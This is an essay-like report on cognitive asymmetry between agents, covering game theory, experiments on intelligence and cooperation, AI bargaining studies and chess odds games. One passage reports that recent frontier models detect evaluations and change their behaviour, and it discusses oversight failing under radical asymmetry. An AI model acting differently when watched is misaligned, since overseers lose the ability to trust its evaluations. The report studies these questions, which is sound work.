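# Cognitive asymmetry between agents and its effects on power, vulnerability and democratic checks

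## What cognitive asymmetry is

Cognitive asymmetry is a large difference between agents in the capacity to reason, plan and predict, including the capacity to predict one another. A game between a club chess player and a chess engine isolates this difference almost entirely, because both sides have the same pieces and rules and can see the whole position. The club player still loses practically every time, because the engine calculates much further ahead and judges the resulting positions more accurately. Stockfish, the strongest engine that runs on ordinary processors, had an estimated rating of 3650 in November 2026 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. In 2014, Hikaru Nakamura was the fifth-highest-rated person in the world, at 2798. The 850-point gap is only a rough guide, because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents, but a club player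 is rated many hundreds of points below Nakamura, so the gap between that player and the engine is larger still.

An agent is anything that selects among possible actions and whose actions affect what happens next. People, ministries, companies and chess programs are all agents in this sense. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) expresses these two conditions as H(A | S) > 0 and MI(A; S′ | S) > 0. The first means that someone who knows the current state S is still uncertain which action A will follow. The second means that learning the action improves the prediction of the next state S′ beyond what S alone allows. The paper adds a diagnostic condition, that uncertainty differ between predicting forwards and backwards in time. Taken literally, the condition on choice depends on how much of the state an observer can access. A chess engine that always plays the same move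 in the same position would fail it for an observer who knew the whole program, but pass it for everyone else. This dependence on the observer does not prevent comparisons of reasoning ability. An agent's strategy is a rule that gives an action for every situation it might meet.

### What the capacity is made of

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. It excludes broader meanings, such as being good at achieving objectives. This restriction is useful because if intelligence meant getting what one wants, the claim that more intelligent agents get their way would be true by definition.

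This report divides the capacity into depth of reasoning, speed, breadth of knowledge, and accuracy in predicting events and people. Depth is how far an agent can follow a line of consequences. The players in *Game Intelligence* (2023) have limited foresight, so they cannot fully reason back from the last possible move to the present one (backward induction). Depth also varies with effort. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, point out that two collaborators with the same information can differ because one has thought hard while the other is relying on a quick impression, perhaps under time pressure. More time would close that gap, but a gap in capacity remains after both sides have thought as hard as they can.

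A faster agent can analyze a problem more deeply in the same time, but often only slightly. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) notes that many problems need computation that grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of variables. If each further half-move in chess multiplies the lines to examine by thirty, a machine thirty times faster gets exactly one half-move further in the same time, unless it also has a clever way of discarding lines, as good engines do. Speed is also an advantage in itself where the first to act wins.

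Breadth is the amount of relevant knowledge an agent can use, such as a surgeon's training, and there is no sharp line between it and possessing information. Accuracy in prediction applies both to natural events and to people, and an agent can be good at predicting one but not the other. A meteorologist may forecast storms well and have no idea how her neighbours will vote, while a confidence trickster may predict people well but not the weather. People are also hard to predict because they may be trying to predict the agent in turn.

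Carlsmith argues that one agent can be ahead of another overall even though agents differ on many dimensions, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though houses differ in many ways. This works when one agent leads on nearly every dimension, but when the leads are mixed, the comparison only makes sense for a given task.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems there that they could not solve alone. *The Deception of Certainty* applies this definition to physicians. Expertise in this sense is relative to both the domain and the people being helped, so it may disappear if either changes. Patients also have an advantage over their physicians in some respects. As *Organising Research and Development for evidence-informed health care* observes, they have deep knowledge of their personal and family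 circumstances, which may bear on a medical decision. Cognitive advantage also depends on the difficulty of the task, so Stockfish's superior search would not help it beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses.

Tools and organisation can change a cognitive gap without anyone becoming cleverer. In April and May 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player, played a single online game against anyone who cared to join the other side, about 143,000 people according to Michigan Public (2025). After six and a half weeks they drew, a result hardly any of them could have expected alone. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports that the participants cast 508,000 votes, wrote more than 30,000 forum comments and had five coaches, one of them a grandmaster. At move five, 35% voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and the sound alternative won by 700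 votes. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, recalled that the discussion later became more organised, with people watching for moves that might lose the game. This is one game, and with a grandmaster advising, it is hard to say how much the crowd contributed. Still, the organised group was stronger than its average member.

Liu and Miao (2025) similarly argue in *Asymmetric Rationality* that differences in the ability to process information and reason can come from expertise, computing resources or bandwidth rather than native talent. For example, a regulatory board with dozens of issues to handle may face an interest group with only one.

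### Information, resources and authority

In 1955 Herbert Simon, the economist whose work began the study of bounded rationality, wrote that real decision-makers are limited by their access to information and their computational capacities (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). An information asymmetry is a difference in what agents know, so it would disappear if they shared every fact, while a cognitive asymmetry would remain. Chess players, for example, both see the whole board, but one may still choose better moves. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) found that most research on disagreements between people and AI systems had treated the disagreements as differences in knowledge, although a person and a machine with the same model of a problem may still decide differently.

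Benthall and Chuang (2012), in *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks*, built two games to isolate the effect. In the simpler game, two players receive the same string of random ones and zeros, and each submits a program that guesses how many ones the string contains. If only one guess is right, that player takes the prize, and if both are right, the players split it. The players differ only in the running time their programs are allowed. One program may take time proportional to the length of the string, so it can count the ones and always be right. The other must finish in a fixed time, however long the string is. Benthall and Chuang call this asymmetry trivial because the weaker program cannot use the whole string, and its disadvantage could also be described as missing information.

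Their other game closes that loophole. Chance draws a table of payoffs for a symmetric zero-sum game, in which the two players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss. Both can read the entire table. Player A has enough computing time to find an equilibrium strategy for any table, here a strategy (possibly a randomised one) that is a best reply to itself. Player B has too little time to find a best reply to such a strategy reliably. By symmetry, A's strategy earns zero on average against itself, and since it is a best reply to itself, no other reply can earn B more than that. On at least some tables, B fails to choose a best reply and loses on average. Every table has some chance of being drawn, so A expects to gain over the whole game. The proof shows that A has an advantage but not how large it is, and the advantage could be almost unnoticeable if B fell short on only one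 table in a million.

The only new thing A could tell B about this game is the answer. If an engine gave the club player its best move, the player would be its equal for that move. So "every fact" has to mean the observations and records that an agent reasons from, not the conclusions it has reached by reasoning. Otherwise every cognitive asymmetry would become an information asymmetry, one answer at a time, and the weaker side would have to take each answer on trust.

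The reverse case is common too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the standard result that a buyer and a seller who each know privately what a good is worth to them cannot be sure of trading efficiently. Each has an incentive to hold out for better terms, at the risk that the other refuses. Because the problem comes from these incentives, making both parties better reasoners may not remove it.

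Most real dealings contain both gaps. In Liu and Miao's model, a sender knows whether the true state is H or L and wants the receiver to choose H either way. Each period, she decides whether to release another piece of evidence, which she cannot forge. The receiver wants to match the truth but has only a fixed number of memory states. In an example with three, he starts undecided. A signal for H moves him up to a state where he settles on H for good, and a signal for L moves him down to a state from which he can climb back. If the sender keeps releasing evidence, H signals eventually move him to the top state even when L is true, although all the evidence is genuine. This strategy would fail if he knew the true state. It would also fail if he had a full memory, because when L was true he would notice that evidence for L was accumulating faster.

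Medicine is a similar mixture, and the sources on it disagree about how far reading helps. *The Impact of Internet Health Information on Patient Compliance* argues that patients who have read up online soon discover that the physician already knew it all and can explain whether it applies to them. It supports this partly with a story about one of the authors and his doctor. *Why the Economic Aspects of Healthcare are not Unique* holds that a patient may now be better informed about a condition than the doctor, and mentions that the chronically ill have more and more information. Both may be right, because years of living with one disease can close the factual gap, but deciding whether a finding applies to a particular patient is a different skill, and I would not expect reading alone to teach it.

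A resource gap is a difference in money, staff, weapons, land or other assets. A cognitive gap is present if one side still comes out ahead when resources are equal, as a chess engine does with the same sixteen pieces (and as Stockfish did against Nakamura in 2014 even after giving him a pawn). The distinction is not sharp, because money buys analysts and computers. *A Quantum Logic of Down Below* counts information, time and computational capacity together as cognitive resources, and ranks types of agent by how much of them they command. That is reasonable for a theory of reasoning under limits, but it obscures the difference between being able to buy cognitive capacity and having it. A rich government that could hire good analysts but has not done so is, for now, at a cognitive disadvantage.

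Legal authority is the recognised right to make a decision or block one. The person who holds it is often the weaker reasoner, as when a minister signs what a cleverer civil servant has drafted.

### Four cases

Someone selling a used car knows that the clutch slips, but the buyer does not. This is mainly an information asymmetry, because an independent inspection removes most of the seller's advantage. With repairs, a mechanic can show the customer every reading from the test equipment, and the customer may still not know whether the gearbox needs replacing. Economists tend to call both cases information asymmetry, along with legal advice and medicine, but only the car sale comes close to passing the sharing test.

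A parent knows more than a small child, owns more, reasons better and has legal authority over the child. As the child grows, these gaps close at different times, and some reverse. A fourteen-year-old may beat his mother at chess and understand her phone better than she does, but he remains under her legal authority until a fixed birthday, regardless of what either of them can do.

The agent with more authority can have less reasoning ability. A legislature writes the central bank's mandate, for example, but the bank's economists understand monetary policy better than most legislators. Publishing all the bank's data would help outside economists a good deal but the average legislator only a little.

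A citizen using an AI adviser is the hardest of the four cases because it involves two gaps. She is better off than before when dealing with an insurer or a tax office, because she can draw on the adviser's knowledge and reasoning. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* makes this hopeful argument about patients, who can now easily look up medical information. But she is the weaker party in relation to the adviser itself, and how much that matters depends on whom the adviser serves. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes a "virtual spokesperson", which represents a third party, from a personal assistant that follows its user through the day, and warns that either could put the user at a significant disadvantage. A rule requiring the adviser to disclose who pays for it would remove an information asymmetry, but the adviser would still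 have a range of persuasive strategies that the paper expects to exceed what any person could master.

### Bounded and radical asymmetry

The idea has no agreed name and no single origin. Benthall and Chuang, who call it computational asymmetry, believed in 2012 that the concept was new to economics, though Simon had already separated the two limits. Liu and Miao use "asymmetric rationality", and the paper on augmented reality uses "intelligence asymmetry". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses "capability asymmetry" and, in places, "epistemic asymmetry". However, in *The TouCAN Codebook*, a scheme for detecting misunderstandings between doctors and patients, "epistemic asymmetry" means a difference in knowledge, so it also covers information asymmetry.

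Rost's main contribution is to divide asymmetries by size into bounded and radical ones. An asymmetry is bounded while the weaker side can still judge the stronger side's work independently, and radical once it no longer can. For example, the gap between legislators and a central bank is bounded if the legislators have their own staff economists, who can check whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. Rost's example of a radical asymmetry is a prospective one, in which a superintelligence has some role in government. A superintelligence here means an artificial system whose abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution across a broad range of domains. Stockfish doesn't qualify because it outplays everyone only at chess, and a system that outperformed every individual but not a well-run ministry wouldn't qualify either.

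Rost denies that a sharp threshold separates bounded from radical asymmetry. This seems right, because judging someone's work takes several abilities. A person may be able to check a result but not the reasoning behind it, or most of a proposal but not the clause that matters. The point at which judgement fails also moves with better staff or tools, or a change of subject.

A companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), ranks six existing arrangements for overseeing AI by increasing asymmetry. They range from sentencing tools in American courts to the voluntary commitments of companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At the low end, the sentencing tool COMPAS is a statistical model that predicts reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers. Courts could not examine how it works because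 the developer claimed a trade secret. Its reasoning is opaque because others cannot see it, but it is comprehensible because anyone with statistical training could follow it if the developer disclosed it. At the high end, recent frontier models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and full access to their weights (the numbers that training sets) and training logs does not resolve the problem.

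The ordering is rough. One of the six arrangements, international nuclear inspection, is an analogy and has no AI capability to rank. A single analyst made all the ratings. Rost also concedes that oversight at the high end may be weak for reasons unrelated to the systems' capability, since the companies designed their commitments to be voluntary.

If radical asymmetry means the condition in which independent judgement fails, then checks that rely on independent judgement fail under it by definition. Evidence is needed to show that a particular gap between particular parties is wide enough to have this effect.

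### Who is on either side

One form of cognitive asymmetry is between humans in general and AI systems, with the AI as the stronger party. The usual limits on how far one mind can exceed another may not apply here. Rost gives the example of a judge who writes a 200-page opinion. It may be hard to read, but a diligent enough reader can follow it because judge and reader share a cognitive architecture, which an AI system may not have. Carlsmith adds that computers and brains differ in possible speed, size, available energy and memory, so the range of human ability is a poor guide to the limits of artificial agents.

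Cognitive asymmetry can also exist between groups of people, when a company, an army or a government has powerful AI and others do not. Both sides then have human purposes, and wider access to the same systems could narrow the gap. Regulators have long faced a milder version of this when overseeing specialised firms. There may also be a gap between the members of the group with AI and their own system, if they cannot judge the advice it gives them.

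The remaining configuration is between enhanced and unenhanced people. Cognitive enhancement means raising mental abilities above their usual level by drugs, genetics, devices or other means. Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, show how unclear "usual" is. If a neurological disease lowers a woman's ability from two standard deviations above the average to one above, curing her is therapy, even though she was above average before the cure. Raising a man from two standard deviations below the average to one below counts as enhancement, but he still has less ability than most unenhanced people. The label is therefore a poor guide to who can outreason whom, and the size of the difference has to be measured directly.

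Bostrom and Roache also question whether an enhancement has to be internal. Laser eye surgery changes the body, while glasses and a personal assistant who handles all the paperwork do not, yet all three let a person do more. If enhancements did not have to be internal, every tool would count as one, but it is not obvious why the skin should be the boundary that matters morally. A person with an AI model on her phone would ordinarily be classed as AI-equipped. If the same model were in an implant, she would be classed as enhanced, although her advantage over her neighbours would be the same.

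## How predicting other agents turns into an advantage

Predicting what someone will do is useful when the best reply depends on it. How useful it is depends on the game, which in game theory is any situation where each side's result depends on the others' choices. In some games, a better predictor repeatedly wins money from a worse one. In others, the worse predictor can remove the advantage by choosing moves with a coin toss, or may even benefit from being predictable.

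### Staying one step ahead

In a classroom game, everyone writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Players who give it no thought might write anything, so their numbers average about 50. Someone who expects this writes 33, which is two thirds of 50. Someone who expects the others to write 33 writes 22, and someone who expects 22 writes 15. This is called level-k reasoning, a model in which a level-k player assumes the others reason one step less and chooses the best response to them.

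If the steps go on forever, the number shrinks to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. But a player who works this out and writes 0 in the first round will usually lose. If everyone else writes 33, the target is close to 22, and 0 is further from it than 33 is. A player wins by reasoning one step further than the others, which requires an accurate idea of how far they have reasoned. Strategic voters have a similar problem when they guess which candidates other people will desert.

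Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, examined whether people who score well on a reasoning test also earn more in this kind of game. They gave 780 University of Arizona students a Raven test, which consists of visual patterns with a missing piece, and classed those in the top half of each session's scores as high ability and the rest as low ability. The students then played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with a target of 70% of the average and a prize of $6 a round. They knew which half each group member came from and saw everyone's choices after every round.

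In the first round, ability made no detectable difference to players' choices, with high scorers choosing 42.9 on average and low scorers 43.6. Over all ten rounds, however, high scorers in mixed groups earned $3.56 more than low scorers, or roughly $21.80 against $18.20, given average earnings of $20. The prize was fixed, so any player's gain came at the others' expense. The gap per round grew over time, reaching $0.79 in the last round.

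The two types chose almost identical numbers on average, so the high scorers in these groups must have won by better matching their numbers to what the other two players were about to do, rather than by choosing lower ones. Gill and Prowse fitted the data with a level-k model in which a level-0 player copies the group's previous average. They found that high scorers reasoned at a higher level when their opponents were also high scorers, while low scorers did not adjust in this way. By the model's estimate, high scorers in mixed groups still earned $4.61 less than they could have with the best level for their situation, and low scorers in those groups earned $7.75 less.

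The ability gap in this experiment was small, averaging 7 points on a 60-question test among students at one university. Agreeable and emotionally stable students also played better, but the effect of cognitive ability was about 75% larger.

### Randomising as protection

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which one side wants to be unpredictable. Two players each put down a coin, showing heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins a point from the second, and if they differ, he loses a point to her. If he guesses her move correctly with probability q, he gains an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points a round. At q = 0.6, this is 0.2 points a round, or 20 points over a hundred rounds.

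She can bring his gain to zero by tossing her coin and leaving it as it falls. Any guess is then right half the time, so q = 0.5 and 2q − 1 = 0, however clever he is. She doesn't need to understand how he predicts her choices, or even know that he is cleverer. But the toss must be random, and she must hide the result until he has chosen. If she only tries to act randomly, she may fall into patterns that he can learn.

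Finding the right odds can take some reasoning. Suppose a match on heads now wins the matcher three points, and the other payoffs stay the same. If she still tosses a fair coin, he can guess heads every time and gain an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point a round. If she shows heads only a third of the time, he averages a third of a point whichever side he guesses, and no other odds would protect her better. The weaker player in Benthall and Chuang's payoff-table game had too little computing time to find such odds reliably.

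Randomising also has drawbacks. A player who tosses a coin can't exploit the other side's habits. The method is also no use when she cares about the choice for its own sake: a patient who picked her treatment at random, for example, would be badly treated even though she would be hard to predict.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Matching pennies is pure conflict. In most dealings, the players can also gain from cooperating, and a player can do badly even if nobody ever guesses his moves. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the usual scoring, both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but when the same two players meet repeatedly, each can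 reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can unilaterally fix a relation between the two players' long-run scores. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant, after a step in the proof. Some are extortionate, meaning that the user's gain above the 1 point each player gets from mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain above that point. With a multiple of three, player X considers only the last round and cooperates with the following probabilities.

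| Last round | X got | Y got | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The general proof uses determinants, but simple algebra is enough for this strategy. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of rounds that end in each of the four ways, in the order of the table, over a very long game. X cooperates in a share a + b of the rounds. Each round's result sets her chance of cooperating in the next, so by the last column this share also equals (11/13)a + (1/2)b + (7/26)c. Equating the two expressions and multiplying by 26 gives 4a + 13b = 7c.

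X's average surplus over 1 point is 2a − b + 4c, and Y's is 2a + 4b − c. Three times Y's surplus is 6a + 12b − 3c, which equals X's surplus exactly when 4a + 13b = 7c. X's strategy guarantees this equality, so X's surplus is three times Y's, whatever Y does.

If Y always cooperates, b and d are zero and 4a = 7c, so X defects in 4 of every 11 rounds. She averages 41/11, or about 3.73 points, and he averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If he always defects instead, X soon stops cooperating for good and both get 1 point per round. Y therefore scores highest by always cooperating, which also gives X her highest score.

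X only has to predict that Y will change his behaviour in whatever direction raises his score, not which move he will make next. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who did this in small steps, against a strategy with a multiple of five, and in every run he ended up at the result most favourable to X. They also proved that a longer memory would not help him, because against an opponent who remembers only the last round, a player who remembers the last thousand does exactly as well as he would have with some one-round strategy. In this game, X's advantage comes from knowing that such strategies exist. Once she has chosen one, according to Press and Dyson, she can leave it running without further attention.

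If Y instead understands what X is doing and thinks she might change her mind, he faces an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Y can refuse by defecting until X offers better terms. He loses 0.91 points a round compared with giving in, but X loses 2.73, so she may well give way first. She could lower the multiple to one, which is a fair split. But Y's understanding gives him bargaining power only while X is paying attention. If she has stopped, his resistance only hurts them both.

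### How extortion fares against populations and people

Extortioners do badly against each other. If two players both use the strategy above, each player's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero, so each player gets 1. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) explain in their review of the theoretical work in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* that a population of extortioners is stuck at mutual defection, and more cooperative strategies can spread in it. Extortioners can still succeed if they adapt more slowly than the players around them. They could also do better by recognising whom they are playing, but according to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), this advantage would not last because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract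 it.

Hilbe and colleagues also tested extortion on people. Sixty German biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing that their opponent was a program. Some programs were extortionate, while others were generous, meaning that they also rewarded cooperation but never came out ahead of the student. The extortionate programs beat their opponents, as the algebra implies, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against extortion, compared with 67.7% against generosity. Against the strongly extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10% less lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

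This looks like the ultimatum game, with the students rejecting a bad offer, but they may also not have had time to learn which choices scored best. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) separated these explanations by having 256 students play either 60 or 500 rounds and telling half of them that their opponent was a computer. Extortion scored higher than generosity only among students who both played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. In that group, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 points a round and the generous one 2.263. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.127, more than it would have scored from constant mutual cooperation.

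So neither time nor knowing that they were playing a computer was enough on its own to make people give in. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. Another reading is that people see little point in punishing something that will not change, although the students knew only that they were playing a computer, not that its strategy was fixed.

People also try to extort each other. In the experiment reported in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, and in other games it made cooperation break down. A stronger position can also make extortion possible without any difference in reasoning. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players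 in the more powerful role behaved extortionately. They earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other 16, and their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

### Gaps that are harmless or useful

When both sides want the same thing, neither is harmed if one predicts better than the other. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station will meet sooner if either is good at guessing where the other will go. The stag hunt is a similar game. Both players do best if both choose "stag", while "hare" gives a smaller but certain payoff, so neither gains by misleading the other.

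Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups of students with high and low Raven scores in several games. In the stag hunt, both kinds of group quickly settled on the best outcome and stayed there. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of another round after each one, both began with similar rates of cooperation, but the high-scoring groups rose to 80–90% while the low-scoring groups remained near 40%. Each player earned 48 points for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 50. A player who broke off cooperation gained 2 points once and risked losing 23 in every later round of the match. Low scorers did this more often, which Proto and colleagues attribute to lapses in carrying out a strategy. Kindness alone doesn't explain the high scorers' cooperation,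 because when the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was low in most groups of both kinds.

When high and low scorers played together in some sessions, the high scorers earned more, but the payoffs of both rose and converged towards the end. Proto and colleagues take this as a sign that the more intelligent players were not extracting a surplus from the rest. The same researchers studied mixing more closely in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), with 214 participants in Heidelberg. Mixed groups cooperated more and earned more overall than separated ones. During roughly the first half of a session, players in low-scoring groups earned about 5.6 units less than players in mixed groups, and players in high-scoring groups earned about 2.5 more. In the second half, the high-scoring groups no longer had a significant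 lead over the mixed ones, but the low-scoring groups were still behind. High scorers in mixed groups also became slower to forgive a defection.

None of these players knew how their partner had scored. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) ran similar games with 430 people and showed some of them each partner's approximate score. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who saw that they had the higher score were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round. Their own first-round payoffs hardly changed, but their lower-scoring partners lost about 2.3 units.

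Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game called the battle of the sexes, in which both players get nothing unless they coordinate, but each prefers a different way of coordinating. When the two payoffs were 48 and 25, higher scorers who knew about the gap insisted on their preferred option more often. Their partners got their own preferred outcome less often, but the higher scorers got theirs no more often, because more attempts to coordinate failed. When the payoffs were 48 and 12, the higher scorers gave way instead, possibly because they expected more resistance from someone with so little to gain by conceding. The ability gap existed whether or not players saw the scores, so the lost cooperation came from players' beliefs about the gap and how they acted on them.

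A weaker reasoner can sometimes gain by committing himself to a fixed strategy. Suppose Y commits to tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying X's previous move. Press and Dyson point out that this is also a zero-determinant strategy, with a multiple of one, so it forces the two long-run scores to be equal. If X keeps demanding three times Y's surplus, both conditions can hold only when both surpluses are zero, and each player gets 1. If she gives up and cooperates, each gets 3, so an X who is good at working out consequences should give up. *Outlearning extortioners* explores "unbending" strategies of this sort as a way to foster fairness. Y doesn't need great intelligence to stick to his strategy, but X has to find out that he won't change it, and she must not have committed herself first.

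### Bargaining through unequal AI models

A cognitive gap can also open between two people of equal ability if each leaves the bargaining to an AI model and one has the better model. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. Both sides were given the retail price. The buyer was also given its budget, and the seller an estimate of the wholesale cost. GPT-4.1 made the most profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, which made the least. That ratio is a little misleading because it divides by a very small profit. GPT-3.5 closed plenty of deals, but on very thin margins.

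The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. One possible reason is that only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and so how far the price could fall. If so, part of the effect comes from an information asymmetry. Zhu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on ability by comparing models within one family. They tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger versions got better prices in both roles.

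Some of the losses had causes other than a stronger opponent. Some buyers went over their budgets or paid more than retail price, and some sellers accepted less than wholesale cost. Buyers with ample budgets also settled too early, while buyers with smaller budgets got significantly bigger discounts on the same products. A tight budget seems to have worked rather like an unintended commitment.

For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each in December 2025 and had a model interview them about what they wanted to buy and which of their belongings they wanted to sell. Models then did all the bargaining in four parallel markets. In two of these, every participant was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one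 of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user about 13% of the price when selling and 12% when buying. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, agents for the same two people agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model, because it had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices.

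The participants with weaker models mostly did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of these ranked their Opus results higher, while 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

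Participants could see the results of all four markets when they answered, but they did not know which model had represented them in each. To notice a price difference of a few dollars a deal, they would have had to compare different sets of items across markets. Some may have noticed it but cared more about getting an item they wanted. They were also colleagues spending the company's money in a friendly market, and people with more at stake might check more carefully.

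## Whether better reasoning outweighs greater resources

In the bargaining experiments, better models won a few dollars from opponents with similar means. The outcome is less obvious when the weaker reasoner has far more money, staff or weapons. Chess allows a direct measurement of this trade-off, because players of unequal strength have long played odds games, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces. The missing pieces stand for the difference in resources, and the difference in playing strength stands for the cognitive gap.

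### Starting without a rook

On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play online against Leela, an engine that judges positions with a neural network. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela started 31 of the 38 games without one of its two rooks. For decades, most players would have expected a master with that advantage to beat any computer. The humans each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Of the 31 games it started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

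With draws counted as half a point, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above the opposition is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 71% when D is about 155. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321, roughly the strength of a FIDE Master, which is two titles below grandmaster.

Leela did far better at the same handicap when its opponents had less time. It won 39 blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, drew 11 and lost 9. Their ratings averaged 2714, so this score gave Leela a performance rating of 2909. In most games the human had three minutes plus two seconds a move, which is five minutes over 60 moves, compared with two hours in Jerusalem. Leela played fast in both settings, so the difference of roughly 600 points mainly reflects what people gain from 24 times as long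 to think.

The figure is probably a little high. Most of the Jerusalem players were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. Against the titled players alone, Leela's performance was 2417, which would reduce the difference to about 490 points. Either way, it would take one of the best players in history to hold Leela at blitz, but only a good master at the slower speed.

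Hikaru Nakamura, an elite chess player, lost a blitz match to the chess engine Leela by 14 to 2, even though Leela started each game without a knight. He later lost another by 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook. Larry Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

### How the engine plays for mistakes

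A chess engine normally assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. This assumption is a poor one when the engine is a rook down, because every move then loses against perfect play. A forum discussion, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), describes a position where one side could either give up a rook or allow a brilliant checkmate. Allowing the mate was the better practical choice, because even a grandmaster might have missed it, whereas giving up the rook was like resigning.

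In general, the engine should choose the move with the highest expected score, weighting each reply by the chance that this opponent will play it. Suppose one move leaves the opponent an easy win, which he finds 98% of the time, and another leaves a win he finds only 70% of the time. If the engine saves the game whenever he misses the win, the second move saves it 30% of the time and the first only 2%, a fifteenfold difference.

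Leela's developers first approximated this with a setting called contempt, which adjusts an ordinary network to play against a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* explains that play got worse when more pieces were missing, and that the network sometimes seemed to play as if its missing bishops were still on the board. The developers then trained a dedicated network on games in which the stronger player started with fewer pieces. This network needs to analyse fewer positions to find reasonable moves, and it avoids forced exchanges, which would simplify the game.

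The Jerusalem games fit this description. Leela won through complicated tactics that masters can usually spot given enough time, and the five human winners simplified into winning endgames. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with 90–92%.

An earlier experiment seemed to show that resources beat intelligence quite easily. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who estimated his rating at about 1100, played Stockfish 14 at several handicaps. With an extra queen, he won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops, he won two out of four. With an extra rook, he lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a win.

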